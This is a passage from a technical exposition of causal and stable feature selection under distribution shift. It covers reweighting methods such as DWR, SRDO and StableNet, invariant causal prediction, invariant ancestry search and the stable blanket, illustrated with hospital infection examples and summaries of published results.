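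Selection that depends only on the features does not cause this problem, because it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Xu and colleagues selected cases this way in their simulations, so S remained the minimal stable set even though two other features closely tracked the outcome.

In the last model in the table, the minimal stable set instead leaves out the direct cause Z. Whether this happens depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose the cost of treatment grows exponentially with severity, as exp(Y). Among patients with the same X1, the average cost is then about 55 times as high when Z is positive as when it is negative, because the exponential function magnifies high values much more than low ones. Z therefore belongs to the minimal stable set for predicting cost but not for predicting severity, even though the causal system is the same.

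### Can the training data reveal a violation?

It seems we could test whether e is independent of X. We would fit a model, compute the residuals (the differences between its predictions and the outcomes), and check whether they are independent of the features.

This fails in the three-variable example. With a = 1, we can write

Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + r, where r = (e − h)/2.

The residual r is uncorrelated with both features and, because all the variables are Gaussian, independent of them. The formula therefore has the form that Xu and colleagues require, with S = {X1, X2}, and would pass the test even though X2 is an effect of severity. Only an intervention would reveal the error. If a new guideline gave every patient one more unit of antibiotics, the prediction would rise by half a unit, but the severity in this model would not change.

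*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) considers pairs of variables in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. It explains that an equation of this kind fits the data in at most one direction, apart from some special cases such as linear Gaussian systems.

To see why, suppose that Y is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a feature is the sum of Y and independent noise with the same distribution. If the feature is 0.1, Y must lie between 0 and 0.1. If the feature is 1, Y could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about Y depends on the feature, so no equation that predicts Y from the feature can have independent noise, and an analyst who checked the residuals would see that they depend on the feature.

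An analyst cannot tell from a failed check which assumption is wrong, though. The residuals would also depend on the features if every feature were a cause and one of them altered the variance, as Z does. Even if the analyst learns from the check that a feature is an effect, that feature remains in the minimal stable set, because membership depends only on what helps to predict Y.

### Are there effects of the outcome among the features?

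Researchers disagree about how often the assumption that no feature is an effect of Y holds. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effects *anticausal* and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. One of their examples is handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label causes the pixels.

Arjovsky and colleagues present both sides in a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that most supervised learning is causal. The labels in an image collection come from people who looked at the images, and several people often label the same image to make the result nearly deterministic. Because the pixels cause the labels, he argues, the labels should depend on the images in much the same way everywhere. Irma replies that some labels do not come from the input, as when the input is an X-ray and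 the label is the result of a biopsy of the same patient's tumour.

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, build their theory on Eric's view. They assume that annotators label each image from the image alone, so the image causes the label and no hidden variable influences both. Grass in a photograph may then be correlated with the label "dog" without causing it. If dogs also appear in photographs without grass, the equality result applies, and the minimal stable set contains only what the annotators responded to.

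*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) proposes a test of causal direction. If editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. A tumour outline that a doctor draws on a scan passes this test, but a biopsy result does not. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) describes diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans as another anticausal task. The disease changes the brain, which determines the pixels, so the pixels are effects of the disease, as symptoms are.

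Much of this disagreement is about what Y stands for. The pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are effects of Y if Y is the digit the writer intended, but causes of Y if Y is the digit a reader saw. A shadow on the lung is similarly an effect of pneumonia and a cause of the radiologist's report. Even when the equality result holds for labels that people assigned, the minimal stable set is the set of direct causes of the label, which need not include any cause of the disease.

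Human labels do not guarantee the other assumptions either. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the labels came from radiologists' reports, so editing an image could have changed its label. But the hospital influenced both the label and the metal token in the image, so for an ambiguous X-ray, the token could help predict the label even after the model had used all the information visible in the lungs.

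In text, too, the causal direction depends on where the labels come from. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts common language tasks by how people collected the data. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the results, parsing and summarisation are causal, because someone reads a text and then produces the parse or the summary. Predicting a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion came before the text. But if a stranger read the review and judged whether it was positive, the text would cause the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* recommends recording the direction when collecting new data, so that later users can handle the two kinds differently.

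Schölkopf and colleagues also give a rough idea of how common each direction is. They sorted the datasets from three earlier comparisons of learning methods, and counted a dataset as causal if its features were mainly causes of the outcome. By this definition, 1 of 8, 3 of 26 and 9 of 31 datasets were causal, or a fifth of the total. They acknowledge that the sorting was subjective, and not all the other datasets were anticausal. In the collection of 31, they judged only seven to contain an effect of the outcome or a feature that shared a hidden cause with it, which leaves 15 unclear.

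Schölkopf and colleagues had some evidence that their sorting captured a real difference. If the features cause the outcome, and the way they do so is unrelated to how the features are distributed, then additional unlabelled cases should not help a model learn P(Y|X). If the features are effects, they may help. The researchers sorted the collection of 31 datasets before they analysed the results. Unlabelled cases reduced the error on all seven anticausal or confounded datasets and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones. These are small numbers, and a method can fail to benefit from unlabelled data for other reasons.

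The assumption is least plausible in medical records, which contain symptoms, test results and treatments as well as risk factors. A model builder could try to exclude effects by using only features that precede the outcome, for example by predicting death within 30 days from today's records. Hidden causes would remain, because an unrecorded aspect of the patient's condition may influence both today's treatment and the risk of death. This approach is also less useful for diagnosis, because symptoms and treatment often begin before anyone records the disease.

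A minimal stable set that includes effects of the target can still be the right set for prediction. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) considers predicting a disease from both risk factors, such as smoking, and symptoms. It assumes that regions differ in how common the risk factors are, but that the disease arises and produces symptoms in the same way everywhere. The probability of disease given the risk factors and symptoms, P(Y|X), is then the same in every region (a covariate shift), so dropping the symptoms would only make the predictions worse.

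But if an outside change acts directly on a symptom or a treatment, as when a hospital adopts new prescribing habits, P(Y|X) will usually change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore note that the usual assumption of covariate shift, that P(Y|X) stays the same whichever features change, implicitly treats all features as causes of Y rather than effects.

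## Estimating the minimal stable set by reweighting the data

When only the distribution of the features changes, a model needs nothing outside the minimal stable set. Finding that set directly from its definition requires an accurate estimate of E[Y|X], which is hard to get with many features and few cases. Xu and colleagues study a family of methods that need only a linear regression, even if the true relation is curved. These methods give some training cases more weight than others so that the features become independent of each other in the weighted data.

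Analysts have long used weights against covariate shift. If they know the test distribution, they can weight each training case by how much more common such cases are in the test data than in training. The methods here are meant for situations in which nobody knows the test distribution. Xu and colleagues call them *independence-driven importance weighting*, and describe them as follows:

1. Learn a positive weight w(x) for each case from its features alone. The weights average 1 and make the features mutually independent.
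2. Fit *weighted least squares*, a linear regression that minimises the weighted average of the squared errors.
3. Keep the features whose coefficients are not zero.

### Two ways to choose the weights

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, introduced Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR). It chooses the weights that minimise

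Σ Cov_w(Xi, Xj)², summed over all pairs of different features,

where Cov_w is the covariance in the weighted data. Many sets of weights can bring this sum to zero, so Kuang and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which makes the solution unique under certain conditions. Their version learns the weights and the regression coefficients together, while the version that Xu and colleagues use learns the weights first.

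Zero covariance rules out only linear dependence. The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), from Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, aims for full independence with the weights

w(x) = P(x1) · P(x2) · … · P(xd) / P(x1, x2, …, xd).

The numerator is how often the combination x would occur if the features were independent, and the denominator is how often it does occur.

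Both are hard to estimate directly when there are many features. Shen and colleagues therefore create an artificial data set by drawing values at random from each original column independently, which breaks all links between features. They then train a classifier to tell artificial cases from real ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being artificial, the case's weight is p/(1 − p), rescaled so that the weights average 1.

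### A table with 30 patients

Suppose exposure X1 has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and infection severity is Y = X1². The records also show whether a patient is in the west wing (V = 0) or the east wing (V = 1). The wing has no effect on the infection, but the hospital puts most patients with low or high exposure in the east wing and most of those with medium exposure in the west wing.

| Exposure | Wing | Severity | Patients | Patients if independent | SRDO weight |
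|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | West | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | East | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1 | West | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | East | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | West | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | East | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

There are 10 patients at each level of exposure, and 12 of the 30 patients are in the west wing. If wing and exposure were independent, each level would have 4 patients in the west wing and 6 in the east. Dividing these expected counts by the actual counts gives the weights.

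Exposure and wing are uncorrelated in this table, so in an ordinary linear regression the coefficient of V is the difference in average severity between the wings. The average is 34/18 in the east wing and 16/12 in the west, so the coefficient is 5/9, even though the wing is irrelevant. A straight line in X1 overestimates severity at medium exposure and underestimates it at both ends, and including the wing partly corrects these errors because the wing is related to exposure in the same curved way.

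With the SRDO weights, each wing has equal numbers at the three levels. The average severity is 5/3 in both wings, and the coefficient of V is zero. The coefficient of X1 is 2 with or without the weights.

The unweighted regression has a lower mean squared error in training, 0.15 compared with 0.22 for the weighted regression. But at a hospital that uses the two wings the other way round, the unweighted regression's error rises to 0.46, while the weighted regression's stays at 0.22. A straight line is a poor model of a square, so neither regression fits well. Once the analyst knows that only X1 matters, a more flexible model that uses only X1 could predict Y perfectly at both hospitals.

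DWR would not help here if it learned the weights first. The covariance is already zero, so DWR would leave all the weights equal and V would keep its coefficient of 5/9. Kuang and colleagues note that analysts can add higher-order terms to the penalty. Adding the covariance between V and X1², which is not zero, would change the weights.

Reweighting matters in this example only because the regression is *misspecified*, meaning it has the wrong form. If the regression had included X1² as a column, it would have given V a coefficient of zero without any weights. Yu and colleagues make the same point about their simulations, where they deliberately fit models too simple for the data.

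### Why a superfluous feature gets a coefficient of zero

A feature is superfluous if it is outside the minimal stable set. In Theorem 5.1, Xu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a superfluous feature gets a coefficient of zero under every weighting that makes the features independent. They assume that the density is strictly positive and that certain weighted averages are finite.

The proof works for relations of any shape. Let V be superfluous. The average outcome given all the features is then some function f of the other features, which may be as curved as we like. The weights depend only on the features, so they change how often each combination counts but not the average outcome for that combination, which is still f. In the weighted data, V is independent of all the other features taken together, and therefore of f. Its covariance with Y is then zero. Because the features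 are also uncorrelated with each other, the coefficient of V is simply

Cov_w(V, Y) / Var_w(V) = 0.

The density must be strictly positive because reweighting cannot add combinations of features that are missing from the data. If the hospital never put a patient with medium exposure in the east wing, no weighting could make wing and exposure independent while keeping all three exposure levels and both wings.

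### A needed feature can also get zero

The guarantee is weaker for features inside the minimal stable set. By Theorem 5.2, each such feature has a non-zero coefficient under at least one suitable weighting, but not necessarily under the one an analyst uses.

Suppose X is the dose of a drug relative to the ideal dose and is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the harm is Y = X². Dose fully determines harm, but the covariance of X and Y is zero because too little is as bad as too much. If X is independent of the other features, SRDO's ideal weights are the same for all four doses, and X gets a coefficient of zero. The weights 0.4, 2, 0.4 and 1.2 would instead give X a coefficient of 6/11, but nothing in the algorithm would lead the analyst to choose them.

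Xu and colleagues say that such failures are very rare. A coefficient of exactly zero is unusual, but with limited data, a coefficient close to zero is enough to miss a feature. This can happen when both too little and too much of something are harmful, which is common in medicine. Two features can also matter only in combination. If Y = X1 · X3, where X1 and X3 are independent with mean 0, neither feature has any covariance with Y.

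Even with unlimited data and perfect weights, a single run may return only part of the minimal stable set, though it usually returns all of it.

### What changes with limited data

With a finite sample, the weights are imperfect and no coefficient is exactly zero. Theorem 5.3 bounds the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those that perfect weights and unlimited data would give. Apart from a remainder that soon becomes negligible, the bound has three parts:

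- **Noise in the outcome.** This part grows with the number of features and the largest weight, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases.
- **Curvature that the linear regression misses.** This also grows with the largest weight and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- **Errors in the weights.** This part is proportional to the mean squared error of the weights and does not contain n, so more cases reduce it only if they also lead to better weights.

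All three grow if the features remain strongly correlated after weighting. The theorem also assumes that the features, the weights and the error of the linear approximation are bounded.

The bound depends on the unknown error of the weights, so analysts can't use it to decide which small coefficients to treat as zero. They have to choose a cut-off themselves.

### The synthetic experiment

Xu and colleagues tested both methods in the earlier simulation, where five of ten features determine the outcome and selective sampling makes two of the others correlate with it. The outcome was a linear function of the five relevant features plus a non-linear term and noise. The non-linear term was a small random neural network applied to three of the features in one version, and a quarter of the product of those three in the other.

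They varied the selection strength r from 1.5 to 3.0. A case became r¹⁰ times less likely to enter the training data for each unit of difference between one of the tracking features and the predictable part of the outcome. That is a factor of about 58 at r = 1.5 and about 59,000 at r = 3.0.

Each method ranked the features using 10,000 training cases. The researchers then trained a neural network on each method's top five features and tested it in the ten test environments described earlier. The baselines were correlation, mutual information, gradient boosting, XGBoost, random forests, ordinary regression, Lasso (a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero) and stochastic gates, which learn a probability of keeping each feature.

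DWR and SRDO identified the relevant features better than all the baselines, and had the lowest average error and the least variation between environments. All methods tended to do worse as r increased. DWR did well with the product but failed with the neural-network outcome when r was large, as expected of a method that removes only linear dependence. SRDO ranked the five relevant features in the top five in all eight rankings that Xu and colleagues list, including those at r = 3.0.

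However, the experiment favoured the methods in some respects. The researchers kept five features because they knew five were relevant, so they tested the ranking but not the choice of a cut-off. Each relevant feature had its own linear term, which made its coefficient unlikely to vanish as in the drug dose example. Before selection, neighbouring relevant features had a correlation of only about 0.24, and the others had none.

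### What the weights cost

Extreme weights waste data, because a few cases then dominate the regression. Shen and colleagues show that the error of the coefficients has two parts, which are roughly proportional to

δ/γ and σ · √(E[w²]/n)/γ.

Here δ is the largest departure from a straight-line relation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ is small when the weighted features are strongly correlated. Reweighting raises γ, which reduces the first part, but it also raises the average squared weight E[w²]. We can therefore think of n/E[w²] as an effective sample size. In the table of 30 patients, E[w²] is 1.5, so the effective sample size is about 20.

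Stronger dependence quickly makes this worse. For two Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the exact SRDO weights have

E[w²] = (1 − ρ²)/√(1 − 4ρ²).

At ρ = 0.4 this is 1.4, so 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 714 unweighted ones. At ρ = 0.5 and above, it is infinite. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap SRDO weights at 5, 10 or 20, which limits the variance but leaves some of the dependence.

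DWR also helped less in simulations with more features. Kuang and colleagues compared it with ordinary regression on 2,000 simulated cases. With 10 features, DWR reduced the total size of the coefficients on superfluous features from 0.243 to 0.052. With 40 features, it reduced the total only from 0.661 to 0.606. DWR has to decorrelate 45 pairs of features when there are 10 features, and 780 pairs when there are 40.

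In the same paper, DWR did worse than ordinary regression in test environments similar to the training data, because the superfluous features were still useful substitutes for the missing non-linear terms. The same pattern appeared when a model trained on one US state was used to predict air pollution in ten. DWR did worse than ordinary regression in states with weather similar to the training state's, and became better as the difference grew.

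In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested the methods on harder simulations, where relevant features had a correlation of 0.9. They also tried averaging ten sets of weights learned from different random starting points, which reduces the variance. The table shows the average error across the test environments. The models without reweighting were ordinary regression for the mainly linear outcome and a neural network for the non-linear one.

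| Method | Linear, 1,000 cases | Linear, 15,000 cases | Non-linear, 15,000 cases | Non-linear, 25,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.221 | 0.249 |
| Stochastic gates, no reweighting | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.177 | 0.176 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.391 | – | – |
| DWR, averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.375 | – | – |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.428 | 0.244 | 0.231 |
| SRDO, averaged weights | 0.392 | 0.418 | 0.163 | 0.151 |
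| SRDO with stochastic gates | 0.399 | 0.353 | 0.130 | 0.126 |

Plain DWR and SRDO were usually no better than a model without weights, and DWR was much worse with 1,000 cases. However, SRDO's errors varied less between environments in the linear tests. Averaging helped every time, but combining SRDO with stochastic gates helped more in three of the four columns. Peng Cui of Tsinghua University co-authored both this evaluation and the papers that introduced DWR and SRDO, so the evaluation is not independent, although its results do not favor the original methods.

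The combination in the last row comes from *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, which argues that only correlations between relevant and superfluous features do harm, so those among relevant features need not be removed. The analyst does not know in advance which features are relevant, so the paper's linear version alternates between estimating how likely each feature is to be relevant and penalising the covariance between features, with a smaller penalty for pairs in which both are probably relevant. The paper also proves that, for a mainly linear outcome, Lasso can find the relevant features without perfect independence if their correlations with the superfluous ones are weak enough.

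### StableNet

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to images. Its method, StableNet, reweights the training images so that the features computed by a neural network become independent. To capture non-linear dependence, it applies random cosine functions to each feature and chooses weights that reduce the covariances between the results. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the weights. Because each training step uses only a small batch of images, StableNet stores a summary of features and weights from earlier batches.

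One test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. When one style supplied five times as many training images as each of the others, StableNet's average accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 72.9% for the same network without reweighting and 76.1% for RSC, the best competing method. When the styles were about equally common, RSC was slightly more accurate than StableNet, at 85.2% compared with 84.7%.

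The gain was larger when the background was misleading. In a test with handwritten digits, 95% of each digit's training images had backgrounds from one picture, and in the test images most backgrounds from that picture appeared behind a different digit. StableNet scored 75.5% and an ordinary network 66.1%. With random backgrounds, the scores were 97.4% and 96.9%.

These results are from 2021 and mostly concern a small network, ResNet-18. They also provide little evidence about minimal stable sets. StableNet returns a trained network rather than a list of features, and its features change during training, so Theorems 5.1 to 5.3 do not directly apply.

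### Effects of the outcome stay in

Reweighting does not remove effects of Y, which can belong to the minimal stable set. In the three-variable example with a = 1, the best prediction from exposure and antibiotics is (X1 + X2)/2. Because this is linear, weighted least squares with unlimited data gives both features a coefficient of 1/2, whatever the weights are.

Kuang and colleagues describe their stable features as causes of the outcome Y, but they assume that in every environment the other features add nothing to the prediction once the stable ones are known. None of their three causal diagrams contains an effect of Y. If prescribing habits differ between hospitals, the assumption fails for exposure and antibiotics, and this failure can't be detected from weights learned from the features at one hospital.

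## Sets that stay invariant across several environments

Data from several hospitals can sometimes show that antibiotics are an effect of an infection rather than a cause, even when data from a single hospital cannot. A set S of features is *invariant* across a collection of environments if the distribution of Y given S is the same in each. This differs from stability, which compares S with the full set of features under a single distribution.

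Suppose two hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies among their patients. X1 has variance 1 at the first hospital and 4 at the second. As before, Y = X1 + e and X2 = aY + h, with a = 1 at both. The table gives the best prediction of severity from each feature set and its mean squared error.

| Set | First hospital | Second hospital | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | No |
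| {X1} | X1, error 1 | X1, error 1 | Yes |
| {X2} | 2X2/3, error 2/3 | 5X2/6, error 5/6 | No |
| {X1, X2} | (X1 + X2)/2, error 1/2 | (X1 + X2)/2, error 1/2 | Yes |

{X2} is not invariant because severity varies more at the second hospital while the noise in prescriptions is the same, so an extra unit of antibiotics is stronger evidence of a severe infection there. {X1, X2} is invariant because the hospitals differ only by covariate shift.

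{X1} is invariant but not stable, because adding X2 would halve the error. If a = 1 at one hospital and a = 2 at another, the best prediction from both features is (X1 + X2)/2 at the first and (X1 + 2X2)/5 at the second, so {X1, X2} is stable at each hospital but not invariant across them.

The same case shows that an invariant set can stop being invariant when a feature is added. This makes invariant sets much harder to search for than stable sets, which remain stable whatever features are added.

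### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a method for finding causes. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) works as follows:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

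With unlimited data from the two hospitals, {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and ICP returns their intersection, {X1}. {X1, X2} is the most predictive invariant set, but ICP leaves out X2 because {X1} is also invariant.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, ICP returns only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. When the set of direct causes passes its test, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so the result can't include any other variable, even if the tests make mistakes on other subsets. ICP can therefore test thousands of subsets without the usual correction for multiple tests.

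Data from several environments can also reveal the direction of causation when data from one environment cannot. In the earlier Gaussian example, Y ← X1 + noise and X1 ← Y/2 + noise gave the same joint distribution. Suppose that something at a second hospital raises the variance of X1 from 1 to 4 without acting on Y directly. If X1 causes Y, the slope of Y on X1 remains 1 and the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. If Y causes X1, the variance of Y remains 2 and the slope falls from 1 to 1/4. In the second case the empty set is invariant, so ICP returns nothing, which is correct because Y has no cause among the features.

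### What the guarantee assumes

ICP's guarantee assumes that the set of direct causes is invariant. Peters and colleagues show that this holds if the environments act on the features but not on the equation for Y, and if no hidden variable influences both Y and its recorded causes. The first condition fails in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, because Mount Sinai's more liberal labelling changed the equation for the label.

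The analyst does not need to know which features the environments changed or how. The analyst can even create environments by dividing a single data set, provided that the variable used to divide it is not an effect of Y. To find out what determines whether a pupil later gets a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues divided the records of 4,739 American high-school pupils into those who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and those who lived further away.

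Dividing patients by the amount of antibiotics they received would not work. Among patients with the same exposure, those who received more have more severe infections on average, so the true cause, exposure, would fail the test.

When the assumptions fail, ICP often returns nothing. Suppose a hidden weakness H affects exposure and severity, with X1 = H + w and Y = X1 + H + e. H has variance 1 at both hospitals, while w has variance 1 at the first and 4 at the second. The slope of Y on X1 is then 1.5 at the first and 1.2 at the second, and the variance of Y also differs, so neither {X1} nor the empty set is invariant. With enough data, ICP rejects both sets, so it misses the true cause, X1, but doesn't return a false one.

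A wrong set may also pass. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the result still usually contains only *ancestors* of Y (its direct and indirect causes).

On simulated data from 100 kinds of causal system, ICP kept the rate of false selections to about 5% or less, while every other method reached 40% or more in some systems. But ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100. LiNGAM, which infers directions from non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

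### Why ICP often returns too little

A method that always returned the empty set would satisfy ICP's guarantee. When the data come from only one environment, every set is trivially invariant, so ICP itself returns the empty set, apart from occasional test errors.

With several environments, the result depends on which variables they affect. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, work out what ICP returns with unlimited data if there are no hidden variables or feedback loops and the environment does not act directly on Y. A direct cause of Y appears in the result in only two cases:

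- The environment acts on it directly.
- It is a direct cause of some other ancestor of Y on which the environment acts.

Suppose age (X3) also affects severity, so that Y = X1 + X3 + e, and the hospitals still differ only in exposure (X1). If age is unrelated to exposure, {X1} is invariant on its own, so ICP misses age. If older patients tend to have more exposure, the average age of patients with a given exposure differs between hospitals. A prediction from exposure alone is then no longer invariant, and ICP finds both causes.

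For linear Gaussian systems, Peters and colleagues prove that invariant causal prediction (ICP) finds all direct causes if each feature is intervened on alone in at least one environment. An environment that disturbs the noise of all features at once can also be enough, but differences between hospitals rarely meet either condition.

Weak tests also make ICP miss causes. Peters and colleagues propose two tests, and the faster one fits a single linear regression to the data from all environments, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each. For {X2} at our two hospitals, this regression has a slope of 7/9, and its errors have a variance of 0.70 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second. With 500 patients at each hospital, the test would miss this difference more than half the time at the 5% level. ICP would then accept {X2} as well as {X1} and return their intersection,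 which is empty.

The slower test fits the regression at one hospital and checks its predictions at the other. It would wrongly accept {X2} in only about one sample in ten. The data from 1,000 patients contain enough information to reject {X2}, but the faster test doesn't use all of it.

In the education data, 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets passed the test. Only two features, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had an effect clearly different from zero across all these subsets.

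When ICP does return something, it can be quite accurate. Peters and colleagues used it to predict which yeast genes influence which others, based on measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the first gene, in a sample not used for that prediction, pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. ICP predicted eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would be correct about 9% of the time, and none of the competing methods got more than two of their top eight right. However, when the researchers relaxed their requirement for how well the model had to fit, ICP got only 9 of 21 right.

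### Minimal invariant sets and ancestors

A *minimal invariant set* is an invariant set with no smaller invariant set inside it. In the two-hospital example, {X1} is the only one, and it is also the set of direct causes. In other cases, a minimal invariant set may differ from the set of direct causes.

Let X0 be household crowding, X1 exposure and Y severity, with X1 = X0 + u and Y = X1 + e. The noise terms u and e have variance 1. Suppose the hospitals differ only in the variance of X0. Given crowding, severity has mean X0 and variance 2 at both hospitals. Given exposure, severity has mean X1 and variance 1 at both. {X0} and {X1} are therefore both minimal invariant sets, although only exposure is a direct cause. Their intersection is empty, so ICP returns no features.

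The features have a strictly positive density here, which guarantees a unique minimal stable set but not a unique minimal invariant set. The minimal stable set is {X1}, because crowding adds nothing once we know exposure.

One remedy is to find the Markov boundary first and apply ICP only to its features. In this example the boundary is {X1}, so ICP no longer tests {X0} and returns the direct cause. If the records also include antibiotics, the boundary is {X1, X2}. Its only invariant subsets are {X1} and {X1, X2}, so ICP again returns {X1}. Restricting the features to the boundary removes the indirect cause, and ICP then removes the effect. Mogensen and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ICP never finds fewer causes when restricted to the Markov boundary. It can still miss causes that the environments do not affect, such as age in the earlier example.

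The main proposal of Mogensen and colleagues is to take the union of all minimal invariant sets instead of the intersection of all invariant sets. They call the method *invariant ancestry search* (IAS) and prove that, with unlimited data, the union has three properties:

- It contains only ancestors of Y.
- It contains everything that ICP returns.
- It is itself invariant.

In the crowding example, the union is {X0, X1}. ICP returns the empty set, which is not invariant there, so it would be a poor basis for prediction.

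The union of the minimal invariant sets contains only ancestors of Y. If we remove every feature that is not an ancestor of Y from an invariant set, the remaining set is still invariant, so a minimal invariant set can't include such features. This argument requires that the environment is not an effect of any other variable. It also requires *faithfulness*, which means that no two variables are independent merely because influences cancel out. With hidden variables, the union still contains only ancestors, but it may not be invariant.

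Mogensen and colleagues prove that we can check whether an invariant set is minimal without testing every smaller subset. It is enough to remove each feature on its own and see whether the remaining features are still an invariant set.

IAS finds more causes than ICP but is more sensitive to weak tests. If the test wrongly accepts {X2} in the antibiotics example, ICP returns nothing, which is unhelpful but not false, while IAS returns {X1, X2}, which includes an effect of Y. As a precaution, Mogensen and colleagues test the empty set at a much stricter level, so that the method returns features only if the environments clearly affect Y. This precaution would not help here, because even a very strict test would detect the difference in the variance of severity, which is 2 at one hospital and 5 at the other.

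The yeast data show the same trade-off. IAS found 23 pairs of genes and ICP found 8, but only 7 of the 23 were correct. With a stricter test of the empty set, more than 80% of the predictions were correct, but there were at most five predictions.

### The stable blanket

ICP and IAS look for causes. For prediction, we may prefer to keep effects of Y that do not disturb invariance. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define the *stable blanket* for this purpose. Given a causal graph without hidden variables or cycles, and a list of the variables on which the environments may act, we can find it in three steps:

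1. Identify the direct effects of Y on which the environments act.
2. Remove these effects and everything they cause in turn.
3. Among the remaining features, take the smallest set given which Y is independent of the others.

The resulting set consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that survived the second step, and the other direct causes of those effects. It is always a subset of the Markov boundary. It is the whole boundary if the environments do not act on any effect of Y, and only the direct causes if they act on every feature.

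Suppose the records contain fever as well as exposure and antibiotics. Like antibiotics, fever equals severity plus independent noise of variance 1. The stable blanket then depends on how hospitals can differ:

| Hospitals may differ in | Stable blanket | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | Exposure, antibiotics, fever | 1/3 |
| Exposure and prescribing | Exposure, fever | 1/2 |
| Exposure, prescribing and treatment of fever | Exposure | 1 |

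In the second row, a pharmacy's bill would have to go too, because it depends on the prescriptions.

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest average squared error among all feature sets that give Y the same conditional mean in every allowed environment. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) find that when people change their features in response to the predictions, the stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes for two common kinds of goal.

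The condition on the conditional mean is weaker than invariance. Mean severity is 0 at both of our hospitals, so even the empty set satisfies the condition, although the variance of severity differs between the hospitals. An analyst who ran ICP with a test that compared only means would therefore get the empty set. This is not a problem for someone who wants the most predictive set that meets the condition.

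Ordinary regression on pooled data can come close to the stable blanket if the environments differ enough. Suppose each hospital adds its own constant amount to everyone's antibiotics, and let V be the variance of this amount between hospitals. In a pooled regression on exposure and antibiotics, the coefficient of antibiotics is 1/(2 + V). It is 1/2 if all hospitals add the same amount, 0.1 if V = 8, and close to zero if V is very large. If the hospitals differ only modestly, the regression still puts considerable weight on antibiotics. Pfister and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems in general. The coefficients of all features outside the stable blanket tend to zero as the interventions become stronger.

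*Stabilized regression* does not need a known graph. It fits a regression on each subset of features, scores it by how little it changes between the observed environments and how well it predicts, and averages the regressions that do well on both. It can find the stable blanket only if every relevant intervention produces a difference in the conditional mean of Y between the observed environments.

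### Hidden variables and feedback

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the definition to systems with hidden variables and systems with cycles, both of which are common in medicine. When some members of a stable blanket are hidden, deleting them and keeping the rest can lose information about Y and may also destroy invariance. Other recorded features may have to replace them.

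The rash from the earlier example, which shares a hidden cause with the infection, is such a feature. If hospitals differ only in their patients' exposure, the rash belongs in the stable blanket.

For the main results, Xiang assumes that the environments do not act on the *district* of Y, which consists of Y and all recorded variables connected to it through a chain of hidden common causes. The earlier case, in which a hidden weakness affected both exposure and severity, violates this assumption because exposure is then in the district and differs between hospitals. No set of features was invariant in that case. But the assumption isn't always necessary. If hospitals treat the rash differently, they act on the district of Y, but exposure alone still gives an invariant prediction. Xiang therefore also considers weaker assumptions.

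The second situation is feedback, as when an infection weakens the patient and the weakness worsens the infection. Xiang treats variables that influence each other in a loop as a single unit. If there are cycles but no hidden variables, there is again a unique smallest set that is informative and invariant. This result requires additional conditions when there are also hidden variables. All these results describe what to read off a causal graph, so the analyst must already have one.

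### Assigning probabilities to sets

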